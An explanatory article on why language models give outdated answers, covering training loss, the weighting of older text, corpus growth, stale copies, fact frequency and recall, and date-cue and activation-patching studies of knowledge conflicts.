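# How the volume of past text skews a language model's picture of the present and of itself

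## Why text about the past outweighs text about the present

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge collection of documents to predict how a piece of text continues. People wrote these documents over many years, mostly describing the world as it was at the time. A model that learns from all of them together can answer a question about today with a fact from several years ago, sometimes even when the newer fact was also in its training data. An *outdated answer* is one that was once correct but no longer is.

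Part of the cause is quantity. Far more text exists about a prime minister who governed for eight years than about a successor who took over in the spring, and ordinary training doesn't give newer text more weight. Whether this imbalance leads to a wrong answer depends on what a model learns from documents that disagree.

### What a model learns from text that disagrees

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, rather than a table of stored replies.

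This first and largest phase, *pretraining*, produces a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, using much smaller and carefully chosen data. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, often followed by training on human preferences between answers. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and doesn't add a removable filter on top.

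A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing from its conversations. Its *training cutoff* is the date of the latest text in its training data. According to Anthropic's specifications, Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, has a cutoff of June 2026 and will be retired no earlier than September 2027. By then, its newest training text will be about fourteen months old. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The two dates are the same for this model, but they can differ, because a model can be trained on text from a given month and still know little about that month.

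When documents conflict, the training penalty decides what the model does about it. For each token the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Suppose a sentence about some office continues with the name A in a share p of the training text and with B in the rest, and nothing else in the context tells the two apart. If the model gives A the probability s, its average penalty is

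L(s) = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

The average loss is smallest when s equals p, so the best predictor reproduces the proportions in its data. Suppose p = 0.96. A model that assigns A 96% has an average loss of 0.168 (with natural logarithms), and one that assigns it 50% has an average loss of 0.693. A model that assigns A 99.9% has an average loss of 0.277, because its loss on the rare sentences about B is so high.

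*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) applies the same standard to weather forecasters. If they announce a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30% of those days. A base model predicts text instead of weather. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that the optimal base model would match its training distribution exactly, though reaching that point would take a prohibitive amount of data.

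Real models only approximate this ideal. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models assigned between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability to the correct solution, whereas copying the proportions would give 50%. Most of the shortfall arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, favoured the correct solution at 59%. The correct solution also received more than half, 55.6%, against one consistent false rule that was constructed differently, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this result.

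A model can depart from the raw proportions of its training text, particularly when the documents on one side of a disagreement contradict each other. When one office-holder succeeds another, the documents from each person's term consistently name that person. Matching the proportions is therefore a sensible first approximation in this case, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

### Averaging over periods

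"Who is the chancellor?" contains no year. Write q for such an undated question, a for an answer and t for a period. Then

P(a | q) = Σₜ P(t | q) × P(a | q, t)

Here P(a | q, t) is the probability of the answer in text about period t, and P(t | q) is the weight of that period, meaning its share of all the text that bears on the question. This is the ordinary rule for averaging over an unknown, so it holds for a well-fitted predictor even if nothing inside the model corresponds to a period. The user wants only P(a | q, now), but the model gives the average over all periods. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trace this effect to training that ignores the dates of documents. A *date cue* such as "As of 2024" helps because it shifts nearly all the weight onto one period.

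If writers produce ten sentences a month naming the current holder of an office, then A, who served for 96 months, is named in 960 sentences, and B, who has served for four, is named in 40. When a question about who holds the office gives no date, the best prediction is 96% A and 4% B, even though B is the right answer and all 1,000 sentences were true when written. At that rate, B would need eight years in office to be named as often as A.

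The answer a user sees also depends on how the software chooses words from the model's probabilities. If it samples in proportion to those probabilities, B comes up four times in a hundred. If it always picks the most probable continuation, the answer is always A until B's probability passes 50%, then always B.

The numbers are invented. Real ones are hard to get, because modern corpora are so large that the prevalence of any specific fact is hard to estimate even with full access to the data (*The Future of Facts*, 2026). The weights also depend on the exact wording of a question, since words can hint at a period. A forum post titled *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* gives examples from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The model answered the title question with "Yes". Asked whether the people ruling Germany on the 7th of December were Nazis, it gave "yes"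 a probability of 100%, compared with 20% for the 12th of December. The attack on Pearl Harbor took place on December 7, 1941, and the date alone seems to make the model treat the question as being about that year.

The post suggests that missing date labels are the cause. People who read "in June" on a forum know which June it was, and a model usually can't. But the post acknowledges that the older GPT-4o more often read such questions the way a person would, which is a problem for this explanation. A few hand-picked questions can't settle the matter, and some commenters thought the newer models were treating them as exam items.

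This averaging matters because text from different years is not interchangeable. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web corpora and tested it on the other years. Predictions got steadily worse as the gap between the two years grew, and they worsened more when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. Models in use face this larger decline, because people always use them after the date of their training data.

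### What growth in writing does to the skew

The office-holder example assumes that people write the same amount every month. If the amount instead doubles every year for eight years, starting from one unit of text in the first year, the eighth year produces 128 of the 255 total units, or about half. The table shows B's share of the sentences under both assumptions when A served 96 months first, with smooth growth in the right-hand column.

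| B's months in office | Constant writing | Writing doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 4 | 4% | 21% |
| 12 | 11% | 50% |
| 24 | 20% | 75% |
| 96 | 50% | over 99% |

With fast growth, B catches up after one year instead of eight, and after two years the skew favours the newer state. A state that lasted longer therefore doesn't necessarily have more text about it.

Actual corpora lean towards recent years. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sampled a million web addresses from C4, a cleaned web crawl from 2019, and looked up when the Internet Archive first indexed each one. By that measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and a small share dated from ten to twenty years before the crawl. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, used a similar estimate and found that two corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR, consisted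 mostly of documents from the preceding five years, while other collections held more from the early 2010s and before. These dates can be too late, because the archive sometimes indexes a page many months after it appears, or too early, because the page may have been rewritten since it was indexed.

A corpus can also grow without people writing more. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of distinct websites doubled in one corpus and tripled in two others in 2017, the year Common Crawl, the public archive behind all three, widened its coverage. How quickly new facts gain weight depends partly on what a crawler visits.

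Dhingra and colleagues also expected web data to lean towards the last five years. Such a lean favours a state of affairs that has lasted three years, but gives little advantage to one that began four months before the cutoff.

### When somebody wrote a text, and what period it describes

Counting documents by their date of writing overstates how much a model has read about the present. A history of the 2008 financial crisis from 2022 is recent text about 2008. In the formula, t stands for the period that a text describes, and for that count the available evidence looks considerably older: in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model with a December 2023 cutoff, the most frequent years in phrases of the form "In [year]" were 2008 and 2010, according to van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

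Copies of old pages add to the surplus of text about the past. Ai2, the institute that builds OLMo, warns that even a recent web crawl can include outdated pages. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this for Wikipedia by searching the RedPajama training set for text resembling 5,000 heavily edited articles and matching every hit to the closest monthly version of the article. Although RedPajama includes a direct copy of Wikipedia from 2023, over 80% of the matching documents were versions from before that year. Old versions remain at other web addresses, often in several copies, while the articles in the newest official copy typically appear once. Filters that remove duplicates miss many of these pages because the versions differ in small ways, such as their citation numbers.

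An old article that says A *is* chancellor will still say so when another site republishes it in 2023, even if A has left office. Such copies are worse than retrospectives for learning who holds an office now. A history book will normally say that A *was* chancellor, often with the years, which gives a model some way to keep the periods apart.

Text from language models may add to the problem. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector over two of their corpora and found that the estimated share of machine-written text was flat until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and rose sharply afterwards. They didn't check what that text describes. But a model with a 2023 cutoff that writes a web page in 2025, without looking anything up, will tend to describe the world as it was in 2023 or earlier.

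The same delays leave the final months before a cutoff thinly covered. When the crawl ends, the news reports about those months exist, but the retrospectives and encyclopedia revisions mostly don't, and other sites have had little time to copy anything. In the office-holder example, suppose each month in office still produces ten original sentences, but also yields one copied sentence in every later month up to the cutoff. B's four months then account for 46 sentences and A's 96 months for 5,904. B's share drops from 4% to under 1%, even though the number of original sentences about each is unchanged. Later crawls will contain more text about B's first months, but a model whose weights are already fixed can't learn from it.

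### Four ways to be wrong about the present

When a model names A although B holds the office, the cause may be *crowding out*, in which the training data includes the newer state but the model answers with the older one because more text supports it. In the formula, P(B | q, now) is high, but the weights P(t | q) favor earlier times. A date cue should therefore make the model more likely to answer B. Deleting 920 of the 960 sentences about A and retraining should also help, by making the two names equally likely.

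*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses the date cue to separate a newer fact that a model lacks from one that it can produce but ranks second. In the second case the model has the newer fact, but this doesn't establish that the amount of text caused the ranking. The paper offers greater past exposure only as a hypothesis, which it tests indirectly.

Suppose instead that B took office after the training cutoff. The model then can't learn P(B | q, now) from its training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes the cutoff as a strict boundary beyond which a model can't give accurate information without consulting outside sources. Deleting text about A might make the model less sure of A, but it would give the model no reason to name B.

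A model can also fail to learn a fact from within its training period because the fact appears too rarely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a well-calibrated base model must make errors on the kinds of arbitrary facts that tend to appear only once. For example, Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

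Scatter of that kind helps identify the cause of an error, because crowding out should repeatedly produce the same old answer, the one that a great deal of text supports. According to Kalai and Vempala, there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. B's forty sentences are well over that threshold, though a particular model may still not learn a fact from its second mention.

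Finally, the text may have been false from the start. If a thousand web pages claim that the office belongs to a third person, C, who never held it, a model may well repeat the claim. Krestnikov's models did little to filter out most errors that followed a consistent rule, and a widely copied falsehood is consistent in much the same way. During training it looks just like an outdated fact, since in both cases many documents agree with one another. But a date can separate A from B because A was the right answer for some period, while C is wrong for every date.

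When a fact has never changed, old text about it only helps. Text from every period gives Paris as the capital of France, so combining the periods gives Paris however they are weighted, and each additional sentence makes the fact less likely to be one that rarely appears. Removing everything older than two years would eliminate a good deal of outdated material, but also most of the support for facts like this one.

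An office that changed hands last month is a harder case, because the answer depends on whether "last month" means the month before the training cutoff or the month before the user asks. If it means the month before the cutoff, B has 10 sentences against A's 960, about 1%. The model may have learned B and ranked it second, or it may not have learned B at all, and a date cue is the way to find out. If it means the month before the user asks, crowding out usually can't be the cause, because the change came after the training text ends. If someone asks Claude Fable 5.1 in December 2026, for example, a change in November came five months after the newest training text. The changes at risk of crowding out are those in the period just before the cutoff. In the two versions of the office-holder example, that period is eight years if people write at a constant rate and about one year if they write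 twice as much every year.

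## How repetition determines which facts a model recalls

A's 960 sentences can crowd out B's 40 only if the model learned B from those 40. Whether a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in training.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made an early large-scale measurement in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). For each trivia question, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both the main name in the question and the right answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with 10 matching documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. The counts are rough. Of 300 matched documents the researchers read, a third contained enough to answer the question and another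 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this using human answers to a second set of questions, and people did best on the rarest facts. That is weak evidence against this explanation, because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them and didn't have to remember the answers.

Their retraining experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4, grouped questions by how many relevant documents the corpus contained (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), and sampled 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did far worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on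 questions that had few, so there was little accuracy to lose. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop. The second model did train for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The experiment shows that the documents cause the recall, but because it removed all the relevant documents at once, it doesn't measure how much each additional one contributes.

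Facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by document count in five separately collected corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97.

### What one encounter does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of repetition by writing passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo on the normal data, inserting each passage ten times, 100 steps apart. (A step is one update of the weights, based on a batch of text.) After every step, they measured the probability the model gave to the key words of each invented fact.

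The probability rose soon after each encounter, then sank again while the model trained on other text. Write R for the share of the gain that remains. Between t₁ and t₂ steps after the peak, it changes by

ΔR ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁)

where a was around 0.2 in most conditions. The model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Forgetting slows down, but the line still reaches zero eventually.

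If a fact is mentioned again before the model has completely forgotten the last mention, the new mention adds to what is left, and over many mentions the fact becomes probable enough for the model to produce it. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between mentions that still allows learning the *learnability threshold*. A fact that comes up less often than this never becomes retrievable, however long training continues, because the model forgets each mention before the next one arrives.

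Suppose training takes 400,000 steps and mentions of A and B are evenly spaced. The model then sees one of A's 960 sentences about every 417 steps, and one of B's 40 every 10,000. If the gain from a mention fades completely in 5,000 steps, the model learns A but never learns B. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the threshold applies to the interval between mentions, so whether the model learns B depends on B's share of the training text. Forty sentences could be enough in a small corpus but too few in one a hundred times larger.

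The threshold is an extrapolation from the forgetting curves, and it depends on how the model trains. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo learned more from each encounter with a fact than the 1-billion one. When the batch was cut to a sixteenth of its size, the projected point of complete forgetting came dozens of times sooner. But more prior training didn't help a model learn a new fact any faster.

The effect of repetition also depends on whether the wording varies. Exact repetitions of a passage produced a bigger immediate gain than paraphrases, but the gain faded faster, and the two ended up at a similar level. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), repeated training on one sentence led to lower accuracy on questions that required the model to apply the fact or combine it with others than training on varied restatements, questions and implications of the same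 fact. This suggests that a hundred near-identical web copies of an old Wikipedia article probably have less effect than a hundred independently written pages, though a good deal more than a single copy.

### Counting mentions in open training data

Ai2 publishes Dolma, the training corpus for OLMo, so researchers can compare what the model recalls with the text it was trained on. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in Dolma that contain both its subject and its answer. The logarithm of that count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was already 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens of training, less than a tenth of the eventual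 1.7 trillion.

A figure like 0.93 describes the trend across many facts, but frequency predicts recall of individual facts much less well. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. In English, this threshold was 108 documents, and it sorted 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so always guessing "recalled" would be almost as accurate. Only seven of the recalled facts fell below the threshold, so nearly all of its 200 or so errors must be facts with at least 108 documents that the model still got wrong.

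In other languages, the exceptions were facts that the model recalled even though they were rare in that language. For Catalan, the threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest was 2,506 documents, but the model recalled 384 facts that appeared in fewer. Liu and colleagues trace most such cases to English text, where the same facts are common. Counting only documents in the language of the question can therefore understate how much a model has read about something.

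In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models of four different designs on the same Wikipedia text. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored between 26% and 33% for facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and between 79% and 89% for facts with more. The larger models did better on the rarer facts but had no consistent advantage on the common ones, which even the smaller ones mostly got right.

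### Predicting recall from size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and frequency into a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the works existed and whether the details were right. Each reference received a quality score from 0 to 1, combining its accuracy with its relevance to the topic. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

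quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the constants to make sense, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the sum in the brackets for climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, is 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, and the predicted quality is 0.58. School dropout prevention in rural areas has 32 works, so the sum is 2.73 + 0.69 − 5.19 = −1.77, and the predicted quality falls to 0.15. The two coefficients imply that ten times as much text about a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model.

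Model size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic frequency brings the formula to 60%. Models with the same number of parameters still differed by as much as 0.23, presumably because of how their developers trained them. The study is correlational, and S is only a proxy for topic frequency in the training data, which the researchers couldn't see. But larger models also recalled less-cited papers, which fits the frequency explanation well. The genuine papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applies this relationship in reverse, using recall of obscure facts to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

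We can't put A's 960 sentences and B's 40 into the formula, because S measures a whole topic and both names belong to the same topic.

### When a frequent fact displaces a rare one

A model that fails to recall something rare usually answers anyway. When Smith and colleagues asked the smallest Llama model for references on political science, eight of the nine it gave were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

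Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google instead of Nokia. In its training data, Bell Labs shared 5,167 documents with Google and 1,744 with Nokia. Google has never owned Bell Labs, so the answer isn't just outdated. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct one did. The other 62% didn't fit this pattern, so co-occurrence is far from a complete explanation of why models get facts wrong.

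Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, called the displacement *knowledge overshadowing* and tried to predict its size. A frequent fact suppresses a related rare one, even when every sentence in the training data is true. When they asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, it answered Kim Jong Un, because the name's association with "North Korea" was strong enough to override "singer".

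To measure this, they trained models from scratch on artificial sentences built from random tokens. The sentences came in pairs of groups that shared most of their tokens but differed in one distinguishing part and in the answer that followed. One group had between 2 and 100 times as many examples as the other. The researchers then counted how often a prompt from the rare group drew the frequent group's answer, and divided this by how often the model gave that answer where it was correct. The resulting rate R followed

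R = α log(ρ / ρ₀)

where ρ is the ratio between the two groups, and α and ρ₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 therefore adds as much error as going from 50:1 to 100:1. R also rose when the distinguishing part was short relative to the rest of the prompt. That matters for date cues, because "As of 2024" is a distinguishing part and a short one. If real questions behave like these artificial sentences, a date cue will sometimes fail simply because the rest of the question points so strongly to the older answer.

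Zhang and colleagues also found more overshadowing in larger models, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models recall more rare facts. Both could be true, because a larger model might be better at recalling an obscure paper and still be worse at separating two nearly identical prompts. But random tokens carry no meaning that could help a model tell such prompts apart, so the overshadowing result is weak evidence about how large models handle real questions.

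Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) test competition more directly in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They describe an answer as a weighted sum over competing associations, or "keys", like the earlier sum over periods. To see whether exposure changes the weights, they invented 50 pairs of people with several facts in common and continued training three existing models on text about them. Some versions of this text linked a shared fact to both people equally often, and others favoured one person by a controlled amount. The models' preference shifted towards the favoured person in every case, and the shift grew with the imbalance.

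| Model | Preference, equal exposure | Preference, largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The figures are differences in log-probability per token. Because the researchers controlled the exposure, the results are causal evidence that relative frequency shifts a model's preference between two candidate answers. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. The researchers trained only the last four layers of each model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to full pretraining.

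### The same fact from two directions

Frequency also affects whether a model accepts a fact when it is stated in reverse. In an example from *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025), an OLMo model agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona.

One test of how repetition affects recall used relations that must hold in both directions, such as marriage. In 1,005 couples, one partner's name appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other's at most about 1,000 times. OLMo2-32B confirmed 70.9% of these marriages when the question began with the famous partner and 45.0% when it began with the obscure one. For couples in which both names were frequent, the figures were 66.6% and 67.3%, which did not differ significantly.

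He and colleagues suspect that famous people usually come first in sentences about them, so the model has had more training in that direction. But their test used only real marriages, so a general tendency to answer yes when a question starts with a famous name would produce the same gap.

The direction of the question could matter even more for an office that has changed hands. If B has replaced A as chancellor, "Who is the chancellor?" contains a common phrase that older text links to A and earlier chancellors. "What office does B hold?" contains a rarer name, but it can't be answered with A's name. A model could fail the first question and pass the second, so a test that included only one of them would give a misleading measure of what the model had learned.

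### Frequent facts lost and rare facts learned

A model can forget a fact even when its training text keeps repeating it, so repetition alone doesn't determine which facts it recalls. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including mentions by pronoun or nickname, and trained models on the text. Every 20,000 steps, they tested which facts a 1-billion-parameter model had gained or lost since the previous test. The model lost 5.2% of the facts that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages and gained 8% of those that had appeared in ten or fewer. It both learned and forgot facts at higher rates when they appeared more often.

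How explicitly passages state a fact may partly explain whether the model recalls it. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". Timing may also matter, since the model gained the most facts in the final 20,000 training steps. This could be because recently learned facts had less time to fade, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, but Gottesman and colleagues didn't isolate either cause.

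Repetition also makes an answer harder to overrule. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it would repeat the false answer. Early in training, it did so in 58% to 78% of cases. Later, it was least likely to do so when the original answer, such as Paris, had often appeared alongside the subject in the training data. This helps when the prompt is wrong, but is less helpful when a user is trying to tell the model that the chancellor has changed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the strength of the effect varies across models, and that the phrasing of a question can substantially change how much a model relies on what it has memorised.

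Krestnikov also ran a version of the experiment on conflicting solutions with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and it suggests that predictability decides between two contradictory answers that appear equally often. All the wrong answers came from the same set of possibilities, but the method of choosing among them varied. When the choice was random, the correct answer received 54% to 57% of the probability. When the choice depended on a digit visible in the problem, the correct answer's share fell to 43% to 45%. Krestnikov can't rule out that the second group of models was simply less sure of the arithmetic, and the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer that the rule selected.

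When the false rule was consistent, the models' preference depended on how often it appeared. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did. An outdated answer is consistent in the same way, so these results give no reason to expect that training would discount it.

### Counting one answer when two have been right

Most of these studies count mentions of a single fixed answer. Dante's birthplace doesn't change, and the invented government of Mars had no competing answer in the training data. Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because a snapshot from one date minimizes contradictory information. That's sensible for studying how models learn facts, but it removes the kind of disagreement that produces outdated answers. Kang and Choi, Zhang and colleagues, and Tong and colleagues do study competition between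 answers, but the wrong answers in their examples were never right, such as "Google" instead of "Bell Labs".

When an office passes from A to B, at least two measures are needed. The frequency of B in the training text bears on whether the model learned B at all, and the ratio of A to B bears on which name it gives. The usual method, which counts documents that mention both the office and a name, would measure these poorly. An article announcing that B has replaced A adds one to each tally, even though it clearly supports B as the current holder. A history of A's government, written last month, adds to A's tally without supporting A as the answer today.

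Conflict between periods may change how much repetition a model needs to learn B. Chang and colleagues suggest that "temporal conflicts in the pretraining data" could shift the learnability threshold, but they didn't measure this. A count also can't show whether a model never learned B or has a *parametric temporal conflict*, where it answers A by default but can produce B when the question includes a date.

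## When a model knows the new fact and gives the old one

To find parametric temporal conflicts, Hossain and colleagues ask each question twice, once without a date and once with a date from the newer officeholder's tenure. If the date reverses which name the model prefers, and the model assigns the newer name a reasonably high probability, they conclude that its parameters (weights) hold both answers.

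### Two conditions and a filter

Write q for the undated question, c for the date cue, and a_old and a_new for the two names. A model has a conflict if

P(a_old | q) > P(a_new | q)

P(a_new | q, c) ≫ P(a_old | q, c)

Every extra token lowers a name's total probability, so Hossain and colleagues compare the average log probability per token. In their measurements, the newer name only has to score higher when the cue is present, even though ≫ means "much greater than".

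A filter then removes facts that the model seems not to know. A record passes only if the model, given the date cue, assigns the newer name an average log-probability of at least −3, or about 5% per token.

One record in the benchmark concerns Deutsche Telekom, where Höttges replaced Obermann, chief executive for seven years, on January 1, 2014. This table uses invented probabilities to show how the test works.

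| Question | Obermann, per token | Höttges, per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the CEO of Deutsche Telekom?" | 40% (log −0.92) | 17% (log −1.77) |
| "As of 2016, who was the CEO of Deutsche Telekom?" | 18% (log −1.71) | 49% (log −0.71) |

Obermann scores higher without the date, and Höttges scores higher with it. Höttges's score with the date, −0.71, is also well above the threshold of −3, so the record counts as a conflict. If the date had raised Höttges to only 3% (log −3.51) and lowered Obermann to 1%, Höttges would still have overtaken Obermann, but the filter would have classified the newer fact as unknown. If Obermann had stayed ahead despite the date, the record wouldn't count as a conflict, even if Höttges had appeared many times in the model's training data.

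Five percent per token is a low threshold. A three-token name can meet it with a total probability of about 0.012%, so "knowing" a fact here means only that the name is a plausible continuation. When Hossain and colleagues put the year before the question and let the models write freely, the models named the newer holder in only 1% to 15% of conflict cases. Partly because these were base models, many continuations contained no name at all, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President."

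### How often conflicts occur

The records come from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and cover heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each record pairs two consecutive holders of an office. The handover had to fall between 2010 and 2024, with a gap or overlap of at most 60 days, and the earlier holder had to have served at least 180 days, long enough for people to have written about them. These criteria left 8,746 records. Software checked the dates and labels in every record, but a planned manual check of 200 was unfinished when the paper appeared.

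Hossain and colleagues tested four base models. They left out assistants because post-training could obscure what a model had stored during pretraining.

| Model | Older name preferred | Passed the filter | Conflict rate among those | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 28.2% | 4.1% | 101 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 39.8% | 7.1% | 248 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% | 481 |
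| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 66.1% | 10.3% | 596 |

Some records describe handovers that are themselves out of date, so the first column of percentages can't be read as a rate of outdated answers. This is one likely reason the figures are close to 50%. In one record, Hollande replaces Sarkozy as president of France in 2012. The undated question asks who *is* the head of state, and neither name has been right since Macron took office in 2017, years before these models existed. The conflict rates have the same weakness, because a model can count as preferring the outdated answer when both options are outdated.

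Conflicts are a minority however we count them. Llama preferred the older name in about 4,720 records, and 596 of these met both conditions and passed the filter, or about one in eight. For the smallest Qwen model, the share was about one in 46. Moving the filter's threshold to −2.5 gives conflict rates of 5.3–11.7% across the models, and moving it to −3.5 gives 3.4–9.3%, with the models in the same order. Models that seem to know more of the facts have higher conflict rates, but the models also differ in size, training data and cutoff, so the reason is unclear.

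The date cue also moved some records from the newer name to the older one. Before filtering, it shifted Llama from the older name to the newer in 7.3% of all records. The share of records where Llama preferred the newer name rose by only 4.5 points, from 46.0% to 50.5%, so 2.8% must have moved the other way. For the smallest Qwen model, 2.4% moved towards the newer name and 1.9% away from it. Some apparent conflicts are probably near-ties, where any change of wording could have changed the model's preference. Near-ties can't explain all the conflicts, at least in the larger models, where the cue moved records towards the newer name more than twice as often as away from it.

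The "As of" cue succeeds in every conflict case by definition, so its success rate is uninformative. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tried putting a shorter cue, "In [year]:", before the undated question. This recovered the newer name in 61% of conflict cases for the smallest model and 78% to 81% for the others. In the remaining cases, the models gave the newer name with the "As of" cue but not with the shorter one. Telling the models to answer with "the current, most up-to-date fact" recovered the newer name in only 15% to 42% of conflict cases, possibly because the models must then work out which year is current.

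Assistants also name former office-holders, even when the question includes a year. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six assistants 3,511 dated questions. Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama-2 answered Toshiba, although Sharp had already taken over. On facts that hadn't changed since its cutoff, Gemma-2-9B gave 763 right answers, 545 that named someone who had held the position at another time and left before the cutoff, and 1,907 that were wrong in some other way. Some of the 545 may reflect ignorance, because the counts don't show whether the assistant could have produced the right name with a different prompt.

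### Changing the answer from inside the model

The models in these experiments process text through a stack of layers, 28 in the Qwen models and 32 in the other two. At each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that the layer reads and updates. The model predicts the first token of its answer from the final hidden state of the last token in the question.

*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. For each conflict case, Hossain and colleagues did the following:

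1. They ran the model on the dated question and saved the last token's hidden state at one layer.
2. They ran it on the undated question, but replaced the last token's hidden state at that layer with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers finish as usual and compared the scores of the two names.
4. They repeated this for every layer.

Nothing else in the undated run changed, so the copied state caused any flip in preference. Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers. At the most effective layer, it flipped the preference in 72% of cases in the smallest model and 82% to 85% in the others.

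In Llama the most effective layer was the last one, where the hidden state all but determines the next token, so copying it amounts to copying the start of the other run's answer. This makes the high rates in late layers less surprising. The layer where the flips begin is more informative, because it shows that the date affects the last token's state only in later layers. Elbadry and colleagues traced the date through their six assistants, using pairs of questions that differed only in the year. In the first half of the network, copying the year's hidden state was enough to restore the original answer. In later layers this had almost no effect, because the information had moved to the name of the country or company in Llama-2 and Mistral, and to the end of the prompt in the other four.

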